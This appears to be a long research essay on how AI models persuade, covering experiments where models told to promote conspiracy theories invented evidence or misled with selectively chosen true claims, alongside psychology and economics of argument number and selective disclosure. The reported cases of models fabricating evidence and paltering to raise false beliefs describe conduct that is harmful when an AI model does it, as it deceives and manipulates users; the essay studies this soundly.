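The truth constraint barely changed how many claims people saw. Costello and colleagues counted an average of 12.6 specific, checkable claims relevant to the participant's theory in each conversation with the standard model, and 12.0 with the truth constraint. The model also wrote around 1,250 words per conversation in both experiments. At the 2025 political experiments' rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 0.6 claims should have reduced the persuasive effect by about 0.2 points, but it fell by more than 7.

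However, those averages combine conversations for and against the theories. They also seem to include claims on both sides, so a model that switched to debunking would still have added to the count. The number of claims *supporting* the theories may have fallen by more than 0.6. But that seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, since the effect also shrank by about a third in conversations where the model did argue for the theory.

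The content of the claims must therefore matter as well as their number. This is consistent with the finding that people can't tell true claims from false ones, because they may still be able to recognize a weak claim. A model arguing for a false theory can invent exactly the evidence it needs, such as a leaked memo or a whistleblower, but if it is limited to true claims, it has to rely on coincidences and unanswered questions.

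This would also explain why false claims seemed to add nothing in the political experiments. Most policy questions have plenty of true evidence on both sides, so a model arguing about bus fares or immigration has little need to make anything up. If that's right, requiring an assistant to make only true claims would make it much less persuasive when it argues for a conspiracy theory but hardly affect it when it argues for a tax cut. Nobody has tested the same requirement on both kinds of topic.

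The accuracy of individual claims may not be the whole explanation either. With the standard model, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, about the average for all such conversations. Under the truth constraint, the most accurate quarter raised it by 5.1 points. Each group contains fewer than 100 conversations, and the second was probably more accurate. Still, the constraint may have made GPT-4o add caveats or admit weaknesses in its case, which would make it less persuasive without changing the accuracy of its claims much.

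### True claims, false conclusions

Even with the constraint, GPT-4o made people more likely to believe false theories, though only about 6% of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between **local truth**, whether each claim in an argument is true, and **global truth**, whether its conclusion is true. They suggest that local truth may be a poor guide to global truth.

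An argument that NASA faked the Moon landings can mislead even when each claim in it is true. NASA lost its original recordings of the Apollo 11 moonwalk, the flag seems to ripple in the footage, and the American government was desperate to beat the Soviet Union. A fact-checker who took these claims one at a time would have to approve them all. But the argument leaves out that television networks kept copies of the broadcast, that the flag hung from a horizontal rod and moved when the astronauts handled it, and that observatories outside the United States tracked the flight.

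Requiring each claim to be true doesn't prevent a model from leaving out context. Costello and colleagues think GPT-4o was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts, omitting context and placing true claims side by side. This is their interpretation of the results, as they didn't measure how often it did each of these things.

Arguments that mislead with true statements would be hard to measure. Jones and colleagues had two people label the persuader's tactics in the same conversations, including the use of technically true but misleading statements. The two agreed less on this label than on any other (0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That's a problem for training an assistant not to mislead, since the training would depend on such labels.

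In their data, persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. But nobody had told them to be truthful, so they had no reason to avoid lying. A persuader who can't lie has much more reason to mislead people with true statements.

A misleading argument might also be harder to correct when its claims are true. After GPT-4o had promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that they had probably seen false claims, and had another AI rebut each one. In the first two experiments, belief fell to 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government controls people with chemicals sprayed from planes rose from 49 to 99 during the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. If every claim is true, a correction has to supply the missing context instead of rebutting the claims.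 But learning that the AI had tried to mislead them may have been enough to change many people's minds.

### Recent models behave very differently

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 with their ordinary safeguards. The prompt again gave them permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told the models to argue for a theory:

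| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief in the theory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The three models that promoted the theories all raised belief by more than GPT-4o had. They may have argued better, but the models in this experiment also wrote about twice as much per conversation.

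Of these three models, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and had the largest persuasive effect. This suggests that a model can get most of the available persuasive effect without lying in nearly every sentence. It doesn't show that lying makes a model less persuasive, because there are only three models and their margins of error overlap.

Researchers told GPT-5.2 to increase people's belief in the theories, but it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. People came away believing the theories less. The model went further than the truth constraint, because it usually wouldn't argue for a false conclusion at all. So a developer can build a capable model that avoids arguing for false conclusions as well as making false claims, at least when the conclusion is clearly false. That approach wouldn't help with a question that has no settled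 answer, such as whether to close a main street to cars.

Safeguards against harmful persuasion don't necessarily stop models from arguing for false claims. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Claude's near-total refusal on these subjects, compared with its 97% compliance on conspiracy theories, suggests that its safeguards depended much more on how dangerous a topic was than on whether the conclusion was true.

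### Does the truth have any advantage?

People may resist false conclusions better when they know something about the subject. Jones and colleagues looked at conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. The AI changed people's minds 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Nearly all of that gap came from confident people. Among those who were 50% confident in their first answer, the gap was about 1 percentage point. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 points, mainly because people who were both confident and right were hard to talk out of their answer.

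Some false answers were also hard for the models to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models told to argue for day 5 gave in 54% of the time. Most false answers were easier to defend. Across all the questions, the models gave in during only 8% of the conversations in which they had to argue for a false answer.

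In a different quiz, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them toward either the right answer or the wrong one. People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. That gap alone doesn't show that true arguments are more persuasive, because many people would have chosen the right answer without any help. If about 71% would have, then Claude raised the share choosing its answer by about 17 points whether that answer was right or wrong.

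Costello and colleagues' data show clearer signs of an advantage for debunking. In the first experiment, debunking and promoting a theory had similar effects on average, but 16% of people moved by 40 points or more after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Grok and Gemini promoted the theory, they increased that share by 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically clear.

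Nobody posted anything, so we don't know whether people would have been as careful in real life. They may have been more willing to believe a theory privately than to risk their reputation on it. Concern for reputation does little to protect someone who asks an assistant about a medicine or a pension, because they can act on a bad conclusion without defending it in public.

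## Why does the number of claims sway people?

Whether a cap on claims would help readers depends on why a larger number persuades them. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations, but their data don't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the claim that matters most to a particular reader. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. We can call these explanations adding, matching and counting.

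### What if the assistant gave only its three best arguments?

Suppose an assistant that would normally give twelve arguments for a conclusion gives only the best three.

If people are swayed by adding up the strength of each claim, an assistant that cuts twelve claims to the best three loses whatever the other nine would have contributed. That is three-quarters of the effect if all twelve are equally strong, and much less if the best three produce most of it.

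If matching explains the effect, how much persuasive power an assistant loses by making fewer claims depends on how well it knows the reader. If each argument independently has a one-in-ten chance of moving a given person, three arguments chosen at random have a 27% chance of including at least one that works, twelve have a 72% chance, and 37 have a 98% chance. An assistant that first asked what the reader cared about could pick the right three and lose almost no persuasive power. Matching would also explain why extra claims seem to add less and less, since a long list has already moved most of the people it can.

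If people are swayed because they count arguments, cutting twelve arguments to three would make the case much less persuasive to readers who aren't weighing them, however good the three are. The assistant could probably recover some of the lost persuasiveness just by mentioning that it has nine more.

The number of claims alone can't explain why people are swayed, because Costello and colleagues' truth constraint left that number almost unchanged but removed most of GPT-4o's power to promote conspiracy theories. Matching claims to what matters to each person seems to explain less than it might, because giving the AI personal details about participants added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments. But an AI can learn what matters to someone from what they say, so it may have had little need for those details.

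Before coaching, the elite debaters in the 2026 experiments made about three claims per conversation and moved opinions by 8.3 points, roughly two-thirds of the AI's effect in the same study. This suggests that an assistant with three good claims could still be very persuasive, although the debaters were skilled people who had chosen the topics, so their results don't test an assistant limited to three claims.

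### Three arguments or nine

Since the 1970s, psychologists have been varying the number of arguments, or reasons for a conclusion, in a message. Tormala and Petty (2007) call it well established that a larger amount of persuasive information persuades people more, "up to some reasonable limit." One argument can contain several fact-checkable claims, so a limit of three arguments would be looser than a limit of three claims.

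The best-known experiment, by the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, appeared in 1984. They had 168 college students read a case for making students pass a comprehensive exam before they could graduate. *Petty & Cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), a Japanese summary of the paper, describes how they varied three things at random:

- The students' personal stake was high (the exam would start next year) or low (it would start in ten years).
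- The message contained three arguments or nine.
- The arguments were all strong or all weak.

One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. One weak argument was that requiring such exams of graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. Afterward, the students rated the proposal on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

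| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| High stake (next year) | Nine persuaded more than three | Nine persuaded less than three |
| Low stake (in ten years) | Nine persuaded more than three | Nine persuaded more than three |

Students with little at stake responded to the number of arguments and hardly at all to their quality, as counting predicts. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to quality. More strong arguments persuaded them more and more weak ones persuaded them less, which fits adding if a bad argument can count against the case. Matching could explain why nine strong arguments worked better than three, but not why nine weak ones worked worse than three.

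Petty and Cacioppo explained the pattern with their elaboration likelihood model, which holds that people scrutinize arguments when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. Otherwise they rely on simple cues, such as how likable the speaker is or how long the list looks. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if strong cases have usually come with longer and more detailed arguments. This rule is sensible when a long case takes work to put together, but it is much less reliable when an assistant can produce one for almost anything.

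The experiment has a weakness in how it defines quality. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo defined strong arguments as those that produce mostly favorable thoughts when people think about them, so it is not very surprising that strong arguments persuade people who think. The objection doesn't affect the finding about number, because counting three or nine arguments doesn't depend on how quality is defined. But each of the eight groups had only about 21 students, so it is important to know whether other researchers found the same thing.

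The evidence that people are swayed by counting arguments is mixed. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read a message with either two or six arguments. She made some of them feel more involved by saying they would discuss the topic at a later session. Six arguments changed the involved readers' opinions more than two did. The others responded to whether the writer was likable, and the number of arguments made no significant difference to them, although counting should have been strongest in this group. Perhaps the writer's likability was an easier cue, or perhaps six arguments didn't look like a lot.

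*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a later experiment, also compared three arguments with nine. To make sure some students cared, the researchers let them vote on the questions in their own final exam. The experiment found no significant overall effect of number. This shows that tripling the number of arguments doesn't reliably persuade people, though it isn't a clear failure to replicate the 1984 result, because the arguments turned out to be of middling quality.

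The part of the theory about quality has stronger support. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) pooled the research on involvement and found that strong arguments persuade people more when the outcome affects them personally. But people were harder to persuade when they were involved because the issue touched their deeper values. Many political questions involve people in this second way, so a voter who cares a lot about immigration may not respond to arguments like a student worried about an exam.

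The 2026 data on AI can't settle whether people were counting claims either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). People who know less may rely on the number of claims because they can't judge the claims themselves, or they may simply learn more from each claim.

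### Why weak arguments can drag down strong ones

In the experiments above, a message's arguments were all strong or all weak. Real messages usually mix the two, and a long mixed list can be less persuasive than a short one. In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley used the term "dilution effect" for a related finding, that irrelevant information about a person weakens the conclusions people draw from relevant information.

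A common explanation is that people average the strength of the arguments they hear instead of adding it up. Suppose a reader scores one argument at 8 out of 10 and three others at 1 each. Including the three weak arguments raises the total from 8 to 11 but lowers the average from 8 to 2.75.

Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, argue that people average when they judge an offer but add when they put one together. In their first study, 12 people imagined selling a package built around an iPod Touch, and 11 of them chose to include a free song download to make it seem more valuable. The other 42 imagined buying the package as a gift, and would pay $242 on average without the song and $177 with it.

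The sellers saw both packages side by side, while each buyer saw only one. This probably explains part of the difference, since few people who saw both would turn down a free song. It could matter for AI assistants too, because people who rate replies for training often compare them side by side, while a user normally sees just one. A rater might prefer the reply with twelve arguments even if the reply with three would convince more users.

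Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, tested the same idea on public campaigns. They showed people either a real list of ten reasons or a shortened list of the strongest two or three:

- Among 34 smokers, the wish to quit averaged 5.36 out of 7 after two reasons and 3.90 after ten.
- Among 107 students, the intention to vote averaged 6.25 after three reasons and 5.54 after ten.
- Among 54 students who wanted to be fit, those who enjoy thinking hard were more inclined to exercise after three reasons (4.99) than after ten (3.66). Those who don't enjoy it leaned slightly the other way, though this could easily be chance.

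The exercise result fits Petty and Cacioppo's theory, because only the careful readers seemed to mind the weaker reasons. The smoking result is harder to explain. Participants rated the eight weaker reasons at 5.79 for seriousness and the two strongest at 6.61, so the average of all ten would be about 6. Yet people who saw the full list rated the dangers of smoking at only 4.80. Either something besides averaging lowered the rating, or the sample of 34 smokers gave an exaggerated result.

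A marketing company, ConversionXL, reran the iPod and smoking studies with more people because the original samples were small, according to its *Testing the Presenter's Paradox*. Speero's *Does the Presenter's Paradox Actually Work in Digital Marketing* reports that the free song lowered the price people had in mind only slightly. The short smoking list suggested more serious consequences, but the long one conveyed more risk. ConversionXL concluded that the averaging effect is weak and depends on context. This isn't academic research, but large effects in small studies often shrink in larger ones, so the conclusion is plausible.

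### How weak is too weak?

In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) studied when extra arguments help and when they hurt. They ran four experiments in Germany, each with 118 to 172 people. They gave participants one strong argument for a proposal, either alone or with three or four weaker ones, and asked them to rate the proposal from 1 to 5.

| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
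|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural center | 3.88 | | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railroad | 3.75 | 3.47 | |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | |
| Annual health check for young adults | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

The health check experiment is the most useful because it tested both additions that helped and additions that hurt. The strong argument was that a check can detect heart disease early. People became more favorable when the argument added that a check can also identify emotional stress, save the health system money and provide diet tips, but less favorable when it added that patients get a free video, a look at life in a hospital and a break from their routine.

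The drops are small, and Obermaier and Koch used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a result to count as significant. With an ordinary two-sided test on the published averages, the railroad result would narrowly miss the usual threshold. They also meant the cultural center's extra arguments to be weak, and classed them as "moderate" only after seeing the result. But the health check experiment confirmed the pattern with arguments whose strength they had measured beforehand.

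Obermaier and Koch describe this as adding in some cases and averaging in others. One rule can cover both if the reader's starting opinion is part of the average, as it is in a standard model of how people form impressions. Say the starting opinion is 0, the strong argument is worth 8, each moderate one 5 and each weak one 1, and all of them count equally. Then:

- the strong argument alone gives (0 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4
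- with three moderate arguments, the result is (0 + 8 + 15) ÷ 5 = 4.6
- with three weak arguments, it is (0 + 8 + 3) ÷ 5 = 2.2

In this model, another argument helps whenever it is stronger than the reader's current opinion. The model also predicts the diminishing returns that the AI experiments suggest, since each new argument makes up a smaller share of the average. An AI that can draw on most of what people have written about a policy may have dozens of decent points to make before it reaches one weak enough to lower the average.

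If so, an assistant that kept only its three best arguments would be somewhat less persuasive when the others were decent and somewhat more persuasive when they were weak. A cap could therefore make an assistant more persuasive by forcing it to drop the arguments that reveal that its case is weak.

Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century, gave similar advice in his *Institutio Oratoria*. He told speakers to present their strongest arguments one at a time, so that nothing around them would obscure them, and to group the weaker ones together. His example is a man accused of murdering someone for an inheritance. The accused expected to inherit, was poor, had creditors chasing him, had offended the dead man, and knew that the will was about to change. Quintilian says that each point is slight, but that together they do damage, if not like a thunderbolt then like hail.

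The modern experiments support the first half of Quintilian's advice better than the second. Nine weak arguments persuaded students less than three did when the students had a reason to think about them. But Quintilian's weak points all address whether the man had a motive, and each strengthens the others. A free video does nothing to strengthen the case for a hospital tour, so the experiments haven't really tested the kind of massing he had in mind.

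### When a long list looks like a sales pitch

A long list can also make people wonder why the speaker is trying so hard. In *When Three Charms but Four Alarms* (2014), Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson gave six groups different numbers of positive claims about five things, such as products on sale. Impressions were best after three claims. According to Wharton@Work's *For Effective Persuasion, Turn the Focus off of Yourself* (2014), further claims turned people's initial interest into skepticism. *When the “Charm of Three” Fades* (2021) replicated the result for advertisements, but found that it depends on how much people visualize the product.

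These studies tested advertising claims, which give people little to weigh, so they don't show that assistants should always stop at three. Even in marketing, the effect disappears when people think the source has no motive to persuade them, according to CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm*. People also need enough spare attention to question the source's motives.

A more recent paper, *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*, reports several experiments in which giving many arguments made the source seem more expert, which helped, but also more intent on persuading, which hurt. The two effects roughly canceled out, leaving little or no overall benefit. In one of the experiments, described by the Rotman School of Management, 369 people saw a social media post with either three or nine arguments. Nine arguments did clearly better than three where people cared most about expertise, and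 clearly worse where they cared most about the source not having an agenda.

Adding more counterarguments seems less likely to backfire when correcting a doubtful claim. Some psychologists had advised fact-checkers to use only a few, in case a long list made people defend the original claim. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested this in *Refutations of Equivocal Claims* (2019). Across three experiments, four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did. Irrelevant counterarguments didn't reduce belief, so people weren't simply counting. A limit strict enough to stop an assistant from flooding people with claims could therefore also make it worse at correcting false beliefs.

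### Would these results apply to a chatbot?

In almost all of this research, everyone in a group read the same message, whether or not it answered their doubts. A chatbot finds out what someone's doubts are and responds to them within a second.

A chatbot should be able to match claims to a reader's concerns more efficiently than a leaflet can. A leaflet needs ten reasons because its author doesn't know who will read it, but someone who tells a chatbot that they worry about cost will get claims about cost. Dilution should also be less of a problem, because the reader sees a few claims at a time, most of them about something they have just raised, and never has to judge a list of 37 as a whole. The chatbot also answers objections as the reader raises them, whereas a leaflet reader might keep them as reasons to disagree.

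Some of the 2026 results fit this account. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Opponents have the most objections, so answering each one should sway them the most. But they also have the most room to shift towards support, and the human persuaders could answer objections too, though more slowly and with fewer facts.

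A chatbot may also arouse less suspicion than an advertiser. Many people think of an assistant as a reference tool with nothing to sell, so a long list of claims might make it look expert without making it look pushy. That would remove one of the main reasons not to pile up arguments. The 2026 experiments don't test this, since participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. But the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, which may have made its claims sound more like information than a pitch.

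### Less time to argue back

People resist persuasion partly by thinking of counterarguments, and the AI's long, fast messages in the 2026 experiments may have left little time for that. A conversation with 37 claims that lasted 14 minutes, the typical length in the first experiment, would give people about 23 seconds per claim, including time to read the messages and type replies.

People in a chat rarely stop to check each statement before answering. Participants could have paused for almost four minutes without ending the conversation, but they had no reason to, because nothing in their own lives depended on getting the policy right.

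Time pressure could change which of the three explanations applies. In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, people need both the motivation and the ability to evaluate what they read. A patient choosing between two drugs is motivated to think carefully, like the students who faced an exam next year. But if twenty claims arrive at once, the patient may not have time to evaluate them and may have to judge the case by how many there are, like the students who didn't expect to be affected. Flooding people with claims could therefore make their number persuasive even to those who care most about the answer.

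There is some evidence against this. The theory holds that opinions based on simple cues fade faster than opinions based on careful thought, but the follow-up survey found no sign that the AI's effect had faded faster than the humans'. However, both effects had shrunk so much by then that the comparison can't rule the idea out.

A more direct test would keep the AI's words the same and give some readers longer to think before they reply. If the theory is right, the extra time should make weak arguments less persuasive and strong arguments more persuasive, because people would notice their flaws and merits. Slowing an assistant down might then protect readers from weak arguments without making strong ones less persuasive, which a limit on the number of claims can't do by itself.

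## What can many true arguments from one side prove?

A long list of claims can sway people for good reasons or bad ones. To tell which, we need to know how far the list should sway someone who reasons well. If a reader correctly believes every claim and knows that the speaker picked them to support a conclusion, how much the list proves depends mostly on how the speaker picked them.

### Twenty-five facts that prove nothing

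Suppose 100 equally important facts bear on whether a policy is good. If the policy is good, 60 of them favor it. If it is bad, 40 do. The reader starts out thinking the policy is equally likely to be good or bad. An advocate who knows all 100 facts always presents 25 that favor the policy.

Those 25 facts should leave the reader's odds that the policy is good at 1 to 1. The advocate has 60 favorable facts to choose from if the policy is good and 40 if it is bad, so the reader would see 25 either way.

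A reader who forgets that the advocate chose the facts will reach a very different conclusion. If the facts had been drawn at random, each favorable one would be 1.5 times as likely with a good policy as with a bad one (60% against 40%). Each would multiply the odds that the policy is good by 1.5, and 25 would raise them to about 25,000 to 1. (This treats each fact as an independent draw. If all 25 came from a single pile of 100, the odds would be more than a million to one.) The advocate hasn't lied and the reader's arithmetic is correct, but the reader has mistaken selected facts for a random sample.

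Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes the same problem with a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell you a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave facts out. Each statement seems to be valid evidence, so an arguer with enough facts to pick from could apparently make you believe anything. Yudkowsky answers that you should also consider how the speaker decided what to say.

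His example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. We can work out what this proves for three kinds of speaker:

- If they decided in advance to report flips 4, 6 and 9, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads.
- If they report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favors tails.
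- If they report three heads whenever there are at least three, the odds are only about 1.4 to 1 that the coin favors heads.

A fact can be strong evidence even when an advocate selected it. Suppose a drug would have a 90% chance of winning a very large trial if it were the safer one, and a 10% chance if it weren't. A win would move even odds to 9 to 1, however eager the advocate was to find it, but only if there was just one such trial. With 20 trials, an advocate for the less safe drug would find at least one win 88% of the time, so citing a single win would prove almost nothing. A useful test is whether the speaker could have said the same thing if the conclusion were false.

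Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing any argument you dislike on the grounds that the speaker selected it. If you already know the best arguments for your own side, you have no reason to suppose the speaker left out better ones, and the speaker's facts still count. People should be most careful when they are new to a subject and have heard only one side. Many people who ask an assistant a question are in that position.

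### When the number of claims is evidence

If we change one rule and require the advocate to present every favorable fact, the reader will see either 60 or 40 and know whether the policy is good. The 41st fact is enough to show that it is good, because a bad policy has only 40. A cap of 25, or any other cap up to 40, would remove this signal.

More realistically, suppose each of the 100 facts has a 60% chance of favoring the policy if it is good and a 40% chance if it is bad. An advocate for a bad policy would still find at least 25 favorable facts more than 99.9% of the time, so 25 would still prove nothing. But they would find 50 or more only 2.7% of the time, compared with 98% for a good policy. An advocate who produces 50 should therefore move the odds to about 36 to 1.

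The point at which a speaker stops can be evidence too. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky says that your confidence should rise as the clever arguer talks and then drop sharply when they finish, because you then know they have no more points. In the first version of the example, stopping at 40 shows that the policy is bad if the advocate was free to continue, whereas stopping at 25 because of a cap shows nothing about the policy.

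Even without a cap, the number of claims an assistant makes is a weaker signal than the number an advocate makes. Assistants usually stop because of their training, a length limit or the way the user asked the question, not because they have run out of facts. An assistant can also keep going by splitting one fact into three or by adding weaker ones. So a cap would lose less information than the example suggests.

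How much an assistant's true arguments prove also depends on whether it is acting as an advocate. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) imagine a speaker who knows how ten people will vote and tells you that three support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you would probably assume that the three are typical and that A is likely to win. If the speaker is trying to persuade you that A will win, the same statement is weak evidence, because the speaker may have picked A's only three supporters.

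Suppose an assistant picks 25 of our 100 facts at random and reports them all, favorable or not. If the policy is good, it will typically report 15 facts for the policy and 10 against. The 10 against cancel out 10 of those in favor, and the remaining five move the odds to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 7.6 to 1. This mixed list is much stronger evidence than the advocate's 25 favorable facts. If the assistant reports only five facts, typically three for and two against, the odds reach just 1.5 to 1. Shortening an unbiased report therefore loses evidence, even though an advocate's list can be cut from 25 facts to five without losing any.

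Most assistants probably fall somewhere in between. They earn no commission, but their instructions, their training or a leading question can make them favor one side, and the reader usually can't tell how much.

### What a seller who can't lie will reveal

The economics paper *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can hide facts but can't lie, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters.

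To see why, suppose a cordless drill runs for one to five hours on a charge, and buyers know that the seller knows the exact figure. Anyone selling a five-hour drill will say so. Buyers who hear nothing will therefore assume four hours at most, which gives the seller of a four-hour drill a reason to speak up. The same reasoning applies down to the one-hour drill, whose seller gains nothing by staying silent.

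Milgrom then supposes that the buyer has time for only some of the facts. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the facts he left out are no better than the weakest one he showed. Readers can apply the same rule to an assistant that gives its best arguments first. If its third argument for a policy is weak, its fourth is probably no better.

The full-disclosure result assumes that the facts are true and that the buyer understands them, knows what the salesman wants, and notices when he leaves something out. An assistant's readers often lack all of these advantages. Fishman and Hagerty (2003) found that a company may not voluntarily disclose facts if too few of its customers can understand them. A reader who can't follow the statistics in a drug trial won't notice when an assistant skips them.

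Knowing how much evidence exists helps even when the reader has time to look at everything presented. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies a sender with a large dataset who can delete observations but can't invent them. If the audience knows how large the dataset was, deleting observations doesn't mislead them, so they learn the truth. Otherwise, the sender can trim the data until they look like a complete dataset from a world more favorable to the sender.

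In our example, someone with 150 facts about a bad policy would have 60 in favor and 90 against. If they left out 50 of the unfavorable ones, they would present 60 for and 40 against, the same as an honest person with 100 facts about a good policy. So a list of pros and cons can be as selective as a one-sided case. In Gao's model, this possibility hurts honest people who have little data, because the audience suspects them of leaving some out.

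*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) varies both how much evidence a sender has and how much they can show. In its model, the sender wants the receiver to guess as high as possible, and the receiver wants to guess correctly. If the sender can show only a fixed number of facts, those facts become worthless as the sender's supply grows. The same happens in our example. If only 50 facts existed, a good policy would have 30 in its favor and a bad one would have 20, so 25 favorable facts would show that the policy is good. With 100 facts, they would not, because a bad policy would also have at least 25 in its favor.

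This is a problem for anyone trying to learn from an assistant that argues one side, because the assistant can draw on a vast amount of writing. But in the model, when the supply of evidence is fixed, the receiver learns more if the sender can show more of it, which is a reason against capping the number of claims.

Farina and colleagues tested these predictions in an experiment where senders could show one or three signals and had up to 50 to choose from. As the model predicts, senders showed better signals when they had more to choose from, and receivers became more skeptical. But receivers still guessed too high on average. A minority of senders seemed reluctant to deceive. When the true value was low, they didn't show their best signals, so their messages were more informative than the model predicts.

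The participants knew exactly how many signals the sender had. An assistant's readers don't, so they will probably find it even harder to be skeptical enough. The researchers also concluded that requiring senders to show a set number of signals does little when senders have many to choose from. Senders already show as many as they can, and the problem is which ones they choose.

### Letting the reader choose the facts

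A limit on claims can help if it also takes the choice of claims away from the speaker. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) found that rules limiting this choice can sometimes make disclosures more informative. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes a version in which the speaker has several equally informative facts and can show only one.

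Suppose there are ten facts, each with a 60% chance of favoring a policy if it is good and a 40% chance if it is bad. An advocate who can pick any of the ten will find a favorable one more than 99% of the time whether the policy is good or bad, so finding one proves almost nothing. But if the reader names one of the ten in advance and it turns out to be favorable, the odds that the policy is good rise from even to 1.5 to 1.

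The best rule in this model puts the facts in a fixed order. When the speaker shows one, the listener assumes that all the earlier ones were unfavorable. Showing the first fact raises the odds to 1.5 to 1. Showing the second leaves them at 1 to 1, because the listener then counts one fact for and one against. Showing the third lowers them, although the third fact is just as favorable as the first.

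A patient could apply this by asking an assistant what the largest trial of a drug found, rather than asking for the best evidence that the drug is safe. But this requires knowing which facts to ask for, which is easier when comparing two drugs than when deciding whether to close a main street to cars.

In their 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the best way to judge a case when the speaker can present only a few facts. In one example, five independent facts each have an even chance of supporting the speaker, which gives 32 equally likely combinations. The listener should agree only if at least three facts support the speaker. If the speaker can present three facts, the listener can require three supporting facts and never make a mistake. If the speaker can present only two, a listener who accepts any two supporting facts will be wrong in 10 of the 32 combinations.

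The listener can do better by dividing the five facts into a group of three and a group of two, and demanding two supporting facts from the same group. Anyone with three supporting facts must have two in the same group, so a speaker with a good case always succeeds. A speaker with only two supporting facts succeeds in four combinations.

The 2001 paper adds an opponent who also knows all five facts:

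| Who can show facts | How the listener decides | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, three facts | Accepts any three | 0 |
| One speaker, two facts | Accepts any two | 10 |
| One speaker, two facts | Accepts two from the same group | 4 |
| Two opponents, one fact each, at the same time | Best possible rule | 5 |
| Two opponents, one fact each, in turn | Best possible rule | 3 |

Hearing one argument and one reply is slightly better than hearing two arguments from the same person, but only if the listener uses a complicated rule about which reply defeats which argument. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a rule simple enough to put into words. The facts were about cities, and a speaker had to answer a fact about one Far Eastern city with a fact about another. With that rule, the listener made seven mistakes, more than with the best rule for a single speaker.

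They also mention a format that avoids mistakes altogether. The first speaker lists three facts that supposedly support their side, and the opponent wins by proving that one of them does not support it. A speaker with fewer than three supporting facts has to bluff, and the opponent knows which claim is the bluff. The listener therefore gets the right answer after seeing proof of one fact at most. But this format needs a well-informed opponent, which someone alone with an assistant doesn't have.

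All of these rules require the listener to know in advance which facts matter and to weight them equally. They are therefore more useful for designing a checklist than for judging an open-ended conversation, where nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts.

### Checking a few of the claims

So far, we have mostly assumed that the speaker's claims are true. Suppose instead that each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, close to the 4% that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fact-checker found. A reply with five claims then has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and a reply with 25 claims has a 72% chance.

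Most readers won't check every claim. If exactly one claim is false and a reader checks three at random, the chance of finding it is 60% in a list of five claims but 12% in a list of 25. A long list therefore makes it much easier to hide one important falsehood.

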